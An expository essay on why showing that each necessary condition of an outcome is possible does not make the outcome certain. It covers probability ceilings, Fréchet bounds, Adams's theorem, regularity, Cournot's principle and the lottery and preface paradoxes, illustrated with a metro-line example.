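# Inferring the certainty of an outcome from the probabilities of its necessary conditions

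## What is the inference, and what would "certain" mean?

Forecasters often begin by listing what would have to happen before some large event could take place. A nuclear war would need weapons and an order to launch them; a new metro line would need money and a tunnel. Such a list is useful, because several narrow questions are easier to answer than one broad one. It also invites a bad inference. Someone works down the list, finds nothing on it impossible, and concludes that the event is certain to happen. In schematic form the argument has three lines:

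1. The outcome O can occur only if C₁, C₂, …, Cₙ all occur.
2. Each of C₁, C₂, …, Cₙ has a positive probability, which means any probability above zero, however small.
3. Therefore O is certain.

The conclusion does not follow. Hardly anyone would accept the argument in this bare form, but the error is harder to notice when someone spends twenty pages showing that each condition is possible and calls the outcome "inevitable" only at the end.

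Suppose a city is building a metro line that can open by 2035 only if it has funding, a permit, a finished tunnel and trains. The probability of funding is 0.9, of a permit 0.8, of a finished tunnel 0.7 and of trains 0.9. All four probabilities are well above zero, so by the argument above the opening is certain. But there is a 0.3 probability that the tunnel won't be finished by 2035, in which case the line can't open on time.

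### The basic terms

A necessary condition is one the outcome cannot occur without, and a sufficient condition is one that guarantees the outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* gives water and oxygen as necessary conditions of human life. They are not sufficient, because both can be present where there is no human life.

An "if" sentence gives both a sufficient condition and a necessary one. If Nellie is an elephant, she has a trunk, so being an elephant is sufficient for having a trunk, and having a trunk is necessary for being an elephant. For the metro, the true sentence is "if the line opened, it had a permit". This lets one infer the permit from the opening, but not the opening from the permit. Everyday English is messier, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. In "if you touch me, I'll scream", people wouldn't naturally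 call the scream a necessary condition of the touch, because the scream depends on the touch and comes after it. For forecasting, it is enough to read "if" as saying what can be inferred from what.

The joint probability of several things is the probability that they all hold. The conditional probability of B given A is the probability of B supposing that A holds. It equals the joint probability of A and B divided by the probability of A, provided that A has a positive probability. On one roll of a fair die, an even number has probability 1/2, and so does a number of at least four. Only a four or a six is both, so their joint probability is 1/3. The conditional probability of rolling at least four, given an even number, is therefore 1/3 divided by 1/2, or 2/3.

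Learning that the number was even raised the probability of "at least four" from 1/2 to 2/3. Two things are independent when learning that one holds leaves the probability of the other unchanged, as with two separate rolls of a fair die. The metro conditions are hardly independent. A city without a permit will probably not have a finished tunnel either, and a city that has found the money can order trains. The four figures give the probability of each condition by itself but not how the conditions depend on one another, so they determine only a range for the probability that all four hold.

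### What the argument leaves out

To get from the premises to the conclusion, someone would have to take four further steps:

- from separately possible to jointly possible;
- from jointly necessary to sufficient;
- from positive probability to probability one;
- from probability one to "must happen".

Outcomes that are each possible may not be possible together. A coin can land heads or tails, but not both on the same toss. William of Ockham, in his fourteenth-century logic textbook *Summa Logicae*, rejected the rule that a general statement is possible whenever all its particular instances are. For example, every contingent statement, meaning one that could be true and could be false, is possible on its own, but contingent statements could not all be true at once, since they include both "it will rain here tomorrow" and "it will not rain here tomorrow". Ockham also answered the objection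 that nothing impossible can follow from what is possible. He replied that this holds for possibilities that are compatible with one another, but that an impossibility can easily follow from incompatible ones.

Conditions can conflict as a group even when every pair of them is compatible. If three people want two seats, any two of them can sit down, but all three cannot. Ockham observed that with infinitely many statements, every finite group may be compatible while the whole collection is not. A forecaster's list is finite, so if the conditions cannot all hold, either one of them is impossible by itself or some specific group of them conflicts, and the forecaster can look for it. For example, a city with money for a tunnel or for trains, but never for both, has a positive probability of getting each but no chance of opening a line that needs both.

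Even if the conditions are compatible and all of them are met, the outcome may not occur, because a list of necessary conditions can be correct but incomplete. The metro line could have its funding, permit, tunnel and trains and still stay shut because an inspector has found a fault in the signals. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, the owner of a locked house needs a key to open the front door without force. Even with the key, a bolt on the inside would keep the owner out.

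The philosopher J. L. Mackie built this incompleteness into his 1965 account of causes, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises. In this account, a cause is at least a necessary part of a set of conditions that together suffice for the effect. The part is not enough alone, and a different set might have produced the same effect. For example, a spark helps to start a fire when there is also fuel and air, but lightning could have replaced the spark. An item on a list of conditions may therefore be necessary for only one route to the outcome. A forecaster who treats it as necessary for the outcome itself will tend to rate the outcome as less likely than it is.

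Some people infer that an outcome has probability one because its probability is positive. Lists of fallacies call this the appeal to probability, or the appeal to possibility. *Appeal to Possibility*, an entry on Bo Bennett's website Logically Fallacious, distinguishes two versions. In one, a person infers from "X is possible" that X is true; in the other, only that X is probably true. Bennett's example is a student with poor grades who applies only to Harvard because admission is not impossible. Bennett reports finding no academic source for the label.

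A close relative is the "fallacy of the possible proof", which the American historian David Hackett Fischer (1970) described in *Historians' Fallacies*. Someone commits it by trying to prove that a factual statement is true or false by showing that it could be. *Torture and Forgery* (2009), a Holocaust Controversies blog post, quotes the passage and describes the fallacy as passing off an unsupported possibility as a probability or even a certainty. Fischer drew on a logician's complaint that lawyers can confuse a jury by dwelling on the possibility that evidence is false, which always remains when the evidence falls short of strict demonstration.

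The inference leads to a contradiction. Every outcome is a necessary condition of itself, so the list of conditions can contain only the outcome, O. Suppose O has a probability of 0.3. Because that is positive, the argument implies that O is certain. But the failure of O has a probability of 0.7, which is also positive, so the same argument implies that the failure of O is certain too. The contradiction comes entirely from treating a positive probability as certainty, since a list containing only the outcome itself is complete and has no conditions that could conflict.

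The inference in the opposite direction, from what is actually the case to what is possible, is safe or nearly so. Dohrn (2023), in *Ab Esse ad Posse Non Valet Consequentia*, describes this principle as almost universally accepted, though he has reservations about contexts in which speakers have narrowed down which possibilities count.

### Three senses of "certain"

Even a probability of one would not settle the matter, because "certain" has at least three meanings and they come apart.

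In the strictest sense, a statement is certain if it is logically necessary, meaning that its denial is a contradiction. An example is "The line will open by 2035 or it will not." Favorable evidence about the tunnel cannot make "The line will open by 2035" certain in this sense, because denying it would still not be a contradiction.

A second meaning is probability one. When an experiment has finitely many outcomes and each has a positive probability, an event with probability one cannot fail, because it has to include every outcome. When there are infinitely many outcomes, an event with probability one can fail. StatLect's *Zero-probability events*, a lecture from an online statistics course, gives the example of a point drawn at random from the line between 0 and 1. Suppose the probability of landing in any stretch of the line equals the length of that stretch. The point 0.5 lies inside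 stretches as short as one likes, and its probability cannot exceed the length of any of them, so it is zero. The same is true of every other point. Yet the draw has to land on some point, and the event that it would miss that point had probability one but did not happen.

Many people find this hard to accept. Wenmackers's *Infinitesimal Probabilities* opens with a 1969 remark by Bernstein and Wattenberg that giving each point on such a line a probability of zero conflicts with the feeling that a dart thrown at the line has some chance of hitting that point. Philosophers use the name "regularity" for the principle that only impossible things should get probability zero. Several of them have proposed to preserve it with the hyperreals, an enlarged number system that contains positive numbers smaller than every ordinary positive fraction. Easwaran's *Regularity and hyperreal credences* disputes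 the proposal and attributes its popularity to two mistakes. Forecasters can ignore this dispute when they deal with finitely many outcomes, and need to consider it only when they argue from endless repetition.

Andrei Kolmogorov, the Russian mathematician whose 1933 axioms are still the standard foundation of probability theory, warned in his book that an impossible event has probability zero, but an event with probability zero need not be impossible. Vovk (2026), in *The non-mathematical section of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe*, accepts this but questions Kolmogorov's further claim that such an event might well occur in a long enough series of experiments. If the number of experiments is fixed beforehand, the chance of seeing the event at all is still zero, because it is at most the sum of the event's zero probabilities in each experiment.

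The third meaning, practical certainty, is a probability so close to one that people act as if the outcome were settled. In *Cournot's principle for measure-theoretic probability*, Galvan (2024) proposes testing for it by choosing an event, running the experiment many times, and checking whether the event occurs in very nearly all the trials. He avoids the phrase "almost certain" because mathematicians already use it to mean probability one.

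Cournot's principle, named after the French mathematician Augustin Cournot, connects high probability with what actually happens. *From Cournot's Principle to Market Efficiency* (Shafer, 2006) states it as the claim that an event of very small probability, singled out in advance, will not happen. Jacob Bernoulli had already reasoned this way in a book published in 1713. He proved that over a long series of independent trials the frequency of an event will very probably be close to its probability, and he then treated "very probably" as a moral certainty, the older name for practical certainty. Cournot's own example, from 1843, was a heavy cone balanced on its tip. This is mathematically possible, but its probability is vanishingly small, and Cournot called it physically impossible. He also made the stronger claim that probability theory bears on the real world only by ruling out such events.

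Opinions on how small a chance of failure can be neglected have differed by many orders of magnitude. In 1777, Buffon called an event morally certain if its probability was 9,999 in 10,000. In the twentieth century, Émile Borel neglected probabilities of one in a million in human affairs, 10⁻¹⁵ on the scale of the earth, and 10⁻⁵⁰ on the scale of the cosmos. Galvan treats the boundary as unavoidably vague, but thinks that any reasonable reading of "close to one" includes probabilities within 10⁻³⁰ of one and excludes those below 2/3. Even by Buffon's standard, the laxer of the two historical ones, no condition of the metro line is practically certain. The most probable condition, at 0.9, has a one in ten chance of failing, a thousand times what Buffon allowed.

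Galvan's test also assumes a repeatable experiment, but a particular metro line is built only once. The mathematician Maurice Fréchet distinguished a weak form of Cournot's principle, that very improbable events happen very rarely over many trials, from a strong form, that a particular very improbable event will not happen on a particular trial. A forecast of a single event needs the strong form, which is also more open to objection. The English logician John Venn counted it a common mistake to suppose that very unlikely things never happen. The statisticians and philosophers Persi Diaconis and Brian Skyrms have called the principle "a remarkably persistent fallacy". Shafer (2024) quotes them in *Modernizing Cournot's Principle* before defending the principle.

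Critics usually appeal to lotteries. An old French state lottery drew five numbers out of ninety, which allows 43,949,268 combinations, and the government ignored the possibility that anyone would guess all five. That was a sensible application of Cournot's principle. But every draw also produced some combination, and each combination had been just as improbable as the rest. The principle therefore cannot cover every improbable event at once, which is why its definition requires the event to be "singled out in advance". Shafer would now drop the talk of certainty. He proposes that forecasters make a limited number of predictions beforehand, choosing only high probabilities that have a simple justification, and then test them by betting. This is a real concession to the critics, but it keeps what was useful in the principle, because the government can still plan its lottery without reserving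 money in case someone guesses all five numbers.

Kolmogorov concluded from this that if two statements are each practically certain, then so is their combination, to a slightly lower degree. But if each of a very large number of statements is practically certain, nothing follows about whether they are all true together. Vovk regards this as uncontroversial and links it to the lottery paradox. In a lottery with a million tickets and one winner, "this ticket will lose" has a probability of 0.999999 for every ticket, but the million statements cannot all be true. This is the clash that Ockham described, except that the statements are close to certain instead of merely possible. An outcome that required every ticket to lose would have a million necessary conditions, each practically certain even by Borel's human standard, yet it could not occur.

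## What do the probabilities of necessary conditions tell us about the outcome?

The probability of a necessary condition limits how probable the outcome can be. If O cannot occur without C, then every possible future that contains O also contains C. The probability of C is therefore the probability of O plus the probability that C holds without O:

P(C) = P(O) + P(C and not O)

The last term cannot be negative, so P(O) ≤ P(C). An outcome is never more probable than anything it requires. The metro line needs a tunnel, which has a 0.7 probability of being finished, so the line has at most a 0.7 probability of opening by 2035. The EA Forum page *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* gives the same rule for any disaster that needs several conditions at once.

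An outcome can be no more probable than its least probable necessary condition. Adding conditions to the list can lower this ceiling but cannot raise it. Long lists tend to give the opposite impression, because a forecaster who shows that a fifth, a sixth and a seventh condition are possible seems to be strengthening the case for the outcome.

Learning that a necessary condition C holds raises the probability of the outcome O, unless that probability was zero. Since O never occurs without C, the probability of O given C is P(O) divided by P(C). If the tunnel had a 0.7 probability of being finished, learning that it was finished would multiply the probability of the opening by 1/0.7, or about 1.43. Learning that the trains had arrived would multiply it by only 1/0.9, or about 1.11, because their arrival already had a probability of 0.9.

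### Why there is no floor

A necessary condition can be almost certain to hold and still do very little to bring about the outcome. Pearl (2019), in *Sufficient Causes*, illustrates this with a fire that needs oxygen and a struck match. The two are equally necessary, so Pearl asks how likely each would be to suffice. He tests oxygen by imagining a situation with no oxygen and no fire, adding oxygen, and asking how probable a fire becomes.

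Suppose that oxygen is present with probability 0.999, that someone strikes a match with probability 0.01, and that the two are independent. Adding oxygen where there was none produces a fire only if someone has struck a match, so its probability of sufficing is 0.01. Striking a match where nobody had done so has a 0.999 probability of sufficing. Making oxygen certain would raise the probability of fire only to 0.01. If nobody has a match, the probability of fire is zero even when oxygen and dry wood are certain to be present, so every condition on a list can be certain while the outcome has probability zero.

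The list should have included the match, but complete lists are hard to write, partly because some necessary conditions are absences. In *Causes and Conditions*, Mackie (1965) imagined experts who trace a house fire to a short-circuit. The short-circuit started the fire only because there was inflammable material nearby and no working sprinkler in the right place. A person listing what a fire needs would easily think of the material and forget the absence of a working sprinkler. Forecasters probably also list what a war or a metro line needs and leave out the obstacles that must be absent.

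Mackie also noticed that people say something is "all that's needed" when they mean that it is sufficient, although the phrase literally means only that nothing else is necessary. Inferring sufficiency from this requires assuming that some condition is both necessary and sufficient for the result, or in other words that whatever happens has a sufficient reason for happening. This assumption may be false. On the standard understanding of quantum physics, all the necessary conditions for an atom of radium-226 to decay are already met, yet the probability that it decays this year is only about 1 in 2,300, and no further condition determines whether it does.

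### Conditions that exclude one another

An outcome can also be impossible because its necessary conditions cannot all hold, even if each one is likely. Suppose a town has planned a bridge, a school and a clinic, but its budget will pay for exactly two of them. If each pair is equally likely, each project has a probability of 2/3, because it belongs to two of the three possible pairs. Any two projects can be built together, but the probability of all three is zero, so a development plan that requires all three will fail.

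The example works for any number of projects. If the town has a hundred projects, money for ninety-nine, and chooses at random which one to leave out, each project has a 0.99 probability of going ahead. But the projects cannot all go ahead, just as the tickets in the lottery cannot all lose.

Even exact probabilities for every pair of conditions are not generally enough to determine the probability of the outcome. Suppose an outcome requires heads on the first of two fair coin tosses, heads on the second, and a third condition. If the third condition is that the tosses match, all three hold whenever both tosses land heads, which has probability 1/4. If the third condition is that the tosses differ, all three cannot hold together. In both cases each condition has probability 1/2 and each pair has probability 1/4, so a forecaster with only those figures could not tell whether the outcome has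 a one in four chance or is impossible.

### The Fréchet bounds

The separate probabilities do still narrow things down. For n conditions with probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ, the probability that all of them hold is

- at least p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ − (n − 1), or zero if that number is negative;
- at most the smallest of p₁, p₂, …, pₙ.

These are called the Fréchet bounds, after Maurice Fréchet, though George Boole had already worked out the idea in the nineteenth century.

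The upper bound is the ceiling result again, because each condition is necessary for all of them to hold. The lower bound comes from the probabilities of failure. Condition i fails with probability 1 − pᵢ. The probability that at least one condition fails is at most the sum of these probabilities, because the sum counts every future with a failure at least once. The probability that no condition fails is therefore at least one minus that sum, which rearranges to the formula above.

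In the metro example, the failure probabilities are 0.1 for funding, 0.2 for the permit, 0.3 for the tunnel and 0.1 for the trains. They add up to 0.7, so the probability that all four conditions hold is at least 0.3. It is at most 0.7, because the tunnel condition has only a 0.7 probability of holding.

Both ends of this range are possible. In a hundred equally likely futures, if the failures never coincide, funding fails in ten, the permit in another twenty, the tunnel in another thirty and the trains in another ten, leaving thirty where everything holds. If the failures coincide as much as they can, the tunnel fails in thirty futures and the other conditions fail only in some of those thirty, leaving seventy. The four figures alone therefore cannot justify a narrower range. Salako (2025), in *Constructive Proofs of Generalized Boole–Fréchet Bounds*, constructs such extreme cases in general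 by laying a strip for each event along a line of length one and rearranging pieces of the strips to change where they overlap.

Salako's results also cover the probability that at least some given number of the conditions hold. For the metro, at least three of the four conditions hold with a probability of at least 0.65. This is because the four failure probabilities add up to 0.7, and futures with two or more failures are counted at least twice in that sum, so their total probability is at most 0.35. The guaranteed minimum of 0.65 is more than double the minimum for all four conditions, which is 0.3. This may be part of why lists of conditions are persuasive. A forecaster who looks at the metro plan will probably find most of it going well, but the opening requires all four conditions to hold.

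The lower bound falls quickly as the list grows, and it reaches zero once the failure probabilities add up to one.

| Number of conditions | Probability of each | Lowest possible joint probability | Highest possible joint probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.9 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0 | 0.99 |

Ten conditions with a probability of 0.9 each could therefore have a joint probability anywhere from 0 to 0.9. If two conditions each have a probability of one in a million, their joint probability lies between zero and one in a million. Multiplying them as if they were independent gives one in a trillion, which could be too low by a factor of a million.

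*Generalized Logical Operations among Conditional Events* (2018) proves the same bounds for combinations of conditional statements, such as "trains, if there is money" and "a tunnel, if there is a permit", using a definition of "and" suited to them. The proof adds the conditions one at a time, and each reduces the lower bound by at most its chance of failing. In the metro example, the lower bound starts at 0.9 for the funding alone and falls to 0.7 with the permit, 0.4 with the tunnel and 0.3 with the trains.

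### From the conditions to the outcome

The range from 0.30 to 0.70 is for the four conditions and not yet for the opening of the line. Because the opening requires all four, its probability is a product:

P(O) = P(all the conditions hold) × P(O given that they all hold)

The four figures do not constrain the second factor. It could be zero, for instance if the signals have a fault that nobody can repair before 2035. The probability of the opening is therefore between 0 and 0.70.

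To put a lower bound on the outcome's probability, a forecaster needs a lower bound on both factors. If comparable cities opened their lines on time in at least nine cases out of ten once they had the money, permit, tunnel and trains, the forecaster might put the second factor at 0.9 or more. The opening would then have a probability of at least 0.30 × 0.9 = 0.27. If there were ten conditions with a probability of 0.9 each, their joint probability could still be zero, so the outcome could have probability zero even if the ten conditions together guaranteed it. To get a single figure instead of a range, the forecaster has to specify how the conditions depend on one another, as the chain rule requires.

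A sufficient condition also sets a floor on the outcome's probability. If S guarantees O, then O is at least as probable as S, because O occurs whenever S does. Rolling a six guarantees an even number, so the probability of an even number is at least 1/6. A sufficient condition doesn't set a ceiling, because the outcome may also occur without it, as when the die lands on two or four.

The ceiling is guaranteed only if the condition is in fact necessary. As the EA Forum page notes, a disaster may occur if A and B both hold, or if C holds. If A and B each have a probability of 0.1 and C has a probability of 0.2, the disaster has a probability of at least 0.2. A forecaster who considered only the route through A and B would have wrongly set the ceiling at 0.1.

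Such a mistake is easy to correct if the forecaster can estimate the probability that O occurs without C, because P(O) is at most P(C) plus that probability. A condition that is nearly necessary therefore still sets a useful ceiling. Suppose there is a 0.05 probability that the city gives up on the tunnel and opens the line on surface tracks. The tunnel is then no longer strictly necessary, and the ceiling rises from 0.70 to 0.75.

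An outcome is certain, in the sense of having probability one, when its necessary conditions are jointly sufficient and each has probability one. The conditions' failure probabilities are then all zero, so their sum is zero and the conditions all hold together with probability one. Because they are jointly sufficient, the outcome also has probability one. Every necessary condition must have probability one, since the outcome cannot be more probable than any of them. The sufficiency requirement can be slightly weaker: the outcome must have probability one given all the conditions, but they need not logically guarantee it.

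This reasoning works for any finite list of conditions, but it can fail for an infinite one. In the random draw from the line between 0 and 1, the probability of missing any particular point is one, but the draw cannot miss every point.

Even when there are only a few necessary conditions, the outcome may not be practically certain just because each condition is. If four conditions just meet Buffon's standard, each has a 0.0001 probability of failing, so the probability that all four hold may be as low as 0.9996. The outcome's probability of failing could then be four times what Buffon allowed, even if the conditions are jointly sufficient.

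### How little "positive" says

Forecasters who use this inference usually argue that each condition is possible, then treat "possible" as if it meant "has a positive probability". Hájek, in *Staying Regular?*, states this step as a schema, known as the regularity principle: if X is possible, then the probability of X is positive. Easwaran applies the principle to degrees of belief, so that a rational person gives a claim probability zero only if she is certain it is false.

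Two good arguments make the principle attractive. The philosopher David Lewis argued that someone who violated it would be stubborn. The usual rule for learning from evidence sets the new probability of a claim to the joint probability of the claim and the evidence, divided by the probability of the evidence. If the claim started at zero, the joint probability is also zero, so no evidence with a positive probability can raise the claim's probability. Brian Skyrms added an argument from betting. A person who gives a claim probability zero should be willing to give away a bet that pays a dollar if the claim is true. If she is not certain that the claim is false, she risks losing a dollar with no chance of gaining anything.

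Easwaran answers both arguments without giving up the standard theory. A claim with probability zero can become probable if the evidence also had probability zero and we use a broader account of conditional probability than the usual ratio. Several such accounts exist. The bet has an expected value of exactly zero, so a rational person can refuse to sell because a loss is possible. Both replies seem right, but they show only that regularity is optional.

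The main objection is that in infinite cases there may be no positive number small enough to be the outcome's probability. If a fair coin is tossed forever, the probability that it lands heads every time is at most 1/2, because the first toss must be heads, and at most 1/4, because the second must be too. It is at most 1/2ⁿ for every n, and zero is the only non-negative real number that meets all these limits. Yet heads every time seems as possible as any other particular sequence.

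Lewis and Skyrms replied by allowing infinitesimals, which are hyperreal numbers greater than zero but smaller than every positive real number. In 2007 Timothy Williamson argued, in *How probable is an infinite sequence of heads?*, that this does not help. Let x be the probability that every toss lands heads. For that to happen, the first toss must land heads, which has probability 1/2, and so must all the later tosses. The later tosses are also an endless series of fair tosses, differing from the whole series only in starting a moment later, so the probability that they all land heads should also be x. Hence x = x/2, and only zero satisfies this equation, even if infinitesimals are allowed.

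Howson (2019), in *Timothy Williamson's coin-flipping argument*, disputes the step that gives the two series the same probability. Williamson justified that step by saying that the two events have the same structure, which Howson denies because one event is a shortened version of the other. *Williamson's coin tossing argument revisited*, a talk abstract, concedes that shifting every toss along by one place preserves probabilities in a provable sense, but maintains that the argument still fails. The reply keeps infinitesimals consistent, but its defenders have to say that an endless run of heads is twice as probable if one starts counting at the second toss, although the coin and the way of tossing it are the same.

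Easwaran's own, more general objection is that the hyperreals add a great many distinctions that nobody's beliefs contain. He agrees with their supporters that a single real number leaves out the difference between an impossible claim and a possible one with probability zero. But the rest of the standard theory already records that difference, because it includes the set of possibilities as well as their probabilities.

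Philosophers have not settled the matter. Hájek, in *What Conditional Probability Could Not Be*, proves that every probability assignment gives some genuine possibilities zero, an infinitesimal, a vague value or no value at all. Thong (2025), in *Not staying regular?*, shows that four claims about rational confidence, including that degrees of belief are ordinary real numbers, cannot all be true. Pruss (2021), in *A Classical Way Forward for the Regularity and Normalization Problems*, observes that endless coin tosses do not come up in scientific practice. For other cases that do, Pruss argues that one can stay within classical probability by choosing an assignment that is regular enough for the purpose.

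A forecaster with a finite list can adopt regularity as a policy, and Lewis's point about stubbornness is a sensible reason to do so. But regularity does little to support the inference. In the town with money for two projects, each project has a positive probability, but the full plan has probability zero. Even when the conditions are compatible, a positive probability can be one in a billion, and if a necessary condition has that probability, the outcome's probability is at most one in a billion.

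## What does a valid proof establish when its premises are uncertain?

Necessary conditions set an upper bound on the probability of an outcome, while a valid argument sets a lower bound on the probability of its conclusion. The premises are jointly sufficient for the conclusion, so the conclusion is at least as probable as the premises all being true. Some people try to reach certainty through a formal argument with faultless steps, which works only if the premises are also certain.

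An argument is valid if its conclusion has to be true whenever all its premises are true. It is sound if it is valid and its premises are in fact true. Here is an argument about the metro line:

1. If the city finishes the tunnel by 2034, the line will open by 2035.
2. The city will finish the tunnel by 2034.
3. Therefore the line will open by 2035.

The argument is valid because nobody can consistently accept both premises and deny the conclusion. It is unsound if the digging runs late, or if the city finishes the tunnel but an inspector finds a signal fault that keeps the line shut.

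Anyone can make an invalid argument valid by adding the premise "if the other premises are true, so is the conclusion". For example, the inference from positive probabilities to certainty becomes valid if one adds the premise that whatever has a positive probability will happen, but that premise is false.

A proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a formal proof against fixed rules, can remove nearly all the risk of an error in the reasoning. It cannot check whether the axioms and definitions fit the world. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) quotes the computer scientist Cliff Jones, who says that mathematics can at most prove that a program satisfies its formal specification, and that whether the specification describes anything useful is not a mathematical question. Suppose engineers prove that the metro's software never opens the doors unless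 the speed reading is zero. The theorem is still true if a sensor sticks at zero, even though the doors can then open on a moving train.

Bloomfield and Rushby also retell a wartime case in which the figures were right but the obvious argument from them was unsound. The US Army Air Force asked a group of statisticians where to add armor to its planes. Planes returning from combat had 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engines. If the part with more holes needs more armor, the fuselage needs armor more than the engines do. But the counts came only from planes that had returned. Abraham Wald, one of the statisticians, realized that planes with heavy engine damage had mostly not come back, so he advised putting the armor where the returning planes had fewer holes.

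Disproving a premise does not disprove the conclusion. If the city never finishes the tunnel, the argument above gives no reason to expect the line to open, but the city might still open it on surface tracks. In the method Bloomfield and Rushby use for safety arguments, a claim that rests on a false premise counts as "unsupported" rather than false.

### Adams's theorem

The American philosopher Ernest Adams worked out what validity guarantees when the premises are only probable. Call one minus a statement's probability its improbability. Adams's theorem is that the improbability of a valid argument's conclusion is at most the sum of the improbabilities of its premises:

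1 − P(conclusion) ≤ (1 − P(premise 1)) + … + (1 − P(premise n))

If the conclusion of a valid argument is false, at least one premise must be false too. By the reasoning behind the lower Fréchet bound, the probability that at least one premise is false is at most the sum of the premises' improbabilities, so the probability that the conclusion is false is also at most that sum.

Suppose a valid argument has ten premises, each with a probability of 0.95, which is high enough that most people would assert any one of them. Their improbabilities are 0.05 each and add up to 0.5, so the theorem guarantees only that the conclusion has a probability of at least 0.5. If the premises are independent, the probability that they all hold is 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60, and the conclusion is at least that probable. With twenty such premises, the guaranteed minimum falls to zero, or to about 0.36 if the premises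 are independent. To guarantee the conclusion a probability of 0.95 from ten equally probable premises, each premise would need a probability of 0.995.

If the premises are consistent and the argument needs all of them, no better guarantee than this follows from their separate probabilities. In the worst case, no two premises are false together, and the conclusion is false whenever any premise is false.

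In a valid proof, the minimum probability of the conclusion depends on the probabilities of the premises, not on the number of steps. If a proof has two premises, each with a probability of 0.99, its conclusion has a probability of at least 0.98, even if the proof takes a thousand steps.

The guarantee is a lower bound on the conclusion's probability, which may be much higher for reasons unrelated to the argument. For example, the sun will almost certainly rise tomorrow, even if someone's argument that it will rests on ten doubtful premises.

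### The lottery and the preface

In ordinary reasoning people seldom carry probabilities from step to step. They accept a claim once it seems probable enough and then use it as if it were settled. The philosopher Henry Kyburg showed in 1961 that this habit leads to a contradiction. Suppose that a person

- accepts any claim with a probability above some threshold short of one;
- accepts whatever follows from all the claims she has accepted, taken together;
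- never accepts a contradiction.

If someone accepts every claim whose probability is above a threshold, and that threshold is lower than 0.999999, she accepts that each ticket in a million-ticket lottery will lose. She then has to accept that no ticket will win. But she also accepts that one ticket will win, because the lottery's rules guarantee it. Any higher threshold below 1 leads to the same contradiction in a large enough lottery.

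David Makinson's preface paradox of 1965 has the same structure as the lottery case. An author has checked every statement in her book and believes each one. She also knows that long books contain mistakes, so she writes in the preface that hers surely does too. Her beliefs, including the one in the preface, cannot all be true, yet each looks reasonable. If the book makes 300 independent statements, each with a probability of 0.99, the probability that all of them are true is about 0.05. The book's statements could all be true, though this is unlikely because there are so many, whereas the lottery claims must conflict because some ticket must win.

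Kyburg gave up the rule about combining claims, so a person may accept that each ticket will lose without accepting that they all will. This fits the arithmetic, but someone who accepts A and accepts B may then have to refuse to accept "A and B". Whenever an argument has several premises, she also has to check separately whether she can accept its conclusion.

Smith, in *Between Probability and Certainty*, keeps the rule about combining claims but rejects the idea that high probability is what justifies a belief. In his main example, a hundred people attend a concert and only one of them bought a ticket. All anyone knows about Joe is that he was there. The probability that he got in without paying is 0.99, but few people would accuse him on that basis, and in many countries a court would not find against him. If a witness testified that she saw Joe climb the fence, people would usually believe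 her, even though witnesses lie and make mistakes often enough that his guilt would probably be less than 99% likely given her testimony.

Smith explains the difference by asking what would have to happen for each belief to be false. If the witness is wrong, something abnormal has happened, such as a lie or mistaken identity. If Joe turns out to be the one person who paid, nothing abnormal has happened, because somebody had to be. On Smith's account, evidence justifies a belief when the belief could be false only if something abnormal had happened. Nobody is then justified in believing that a particular ticket will lose, because a win would not be abnormal, so the lottery paradox does not arise. On this account, if several premises are each justified, what follows from them together is justified too.

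Smith's account has the awkward consequence that a person can be justified in believing something improbable. An author with good evidence for each of 300 statements could be justified in believing them all together, even if the probability that they are all true is only 0.05. Smith thinks this may be correct. His account is a serious proposal about when to believe something and when to punish someone for it. It does not help a forecaster whose conclusion rests on ten premises, because the odds at which she should bet on all ten are the same whether or not she is justified in believing them.

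### When the argument itself may be wrong

Adams's theorem assumes that the argument really is valid and that the forecaster has listed every premise. People make mistakes about both. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, propose a correction for this. Let X be the outcome and A the statement that the argument about X is sound. A report that calculates the probability of X has really calculated the probability of X given A. The overall probability is

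P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

Suppose an argument has a 0.9 probability of being right. If it is right, X is certain, and if it is wrong, X has a probability of 0.2. Then P(X) = 1 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.92. The chance that the argument is right sets a floor of 0.9, and the other 0.02 comes from the possibility that X happens even though the argument is wrong. However rigorous the argument's conclusion is, it cannot make up for the 0.1 chance that the argument is wrong. With the same 0.9 chance of the argument being right, P(X) could reach 0.99 only if X were 90% likely even when the argument is wrong.

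Ord and colleagues were mainly concerned with catastrophes that experts had called extremely unlikely. In their example, a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The report's argument looks very solid, so a reader gives it only a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and gives the catastrophe only a one in a thousand chance if it is. The possibility of a flaw therefore adds 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million, to the probability of the catastrophe. The total is about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the argument is flawed.

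*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports an even more extreme figure from the debate over whether the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, could create a dangerous black hole. The physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. If the physics behind that figure had a one in a thousand chance of being wrong, and disaster had a one in a billion chance in that case, the overall probability of disaster would be about 10⁻¹². That is still tiny, but it is so much larger than 10⁻⁴⁰ that Mangano's figure contributes almost nothing to the total.

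A one in a thousand chance of a serious flaw is not a pessimistic assumption. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in a thousand and one in a hundred biomedical papers if they all received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff get the dose wrong in roughly 1 to 2% of cases, even though a mistake can kill a patient. To make the chance of a flaw easier to estimate, Ord and colleagues divide the ways an argument can fail into three: the underlying theory may be inadequate, the model may apply the theory badly, or someone may have miscalculated. If the theory has a 0.99 probability of being adequate, the model has a 0.95 probability of being right given an adequate theory, and the calculation has a 0.99 probability of being correct, the argument is right with a probability of about 0.93.

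Ord and colleagues agree that a possible flaw in an argument makes a mid-range probability less reliable without making it too low. But when an argument puts the probability of X at one in a billion, almost any other value is higher, so doubt about the argument pushes the estimate up. For the same reason, doubt pushes an estimate of 0.999999 down. A claimed proof that an outcome is certain puts its probability at 1, so any correction can only lower it.

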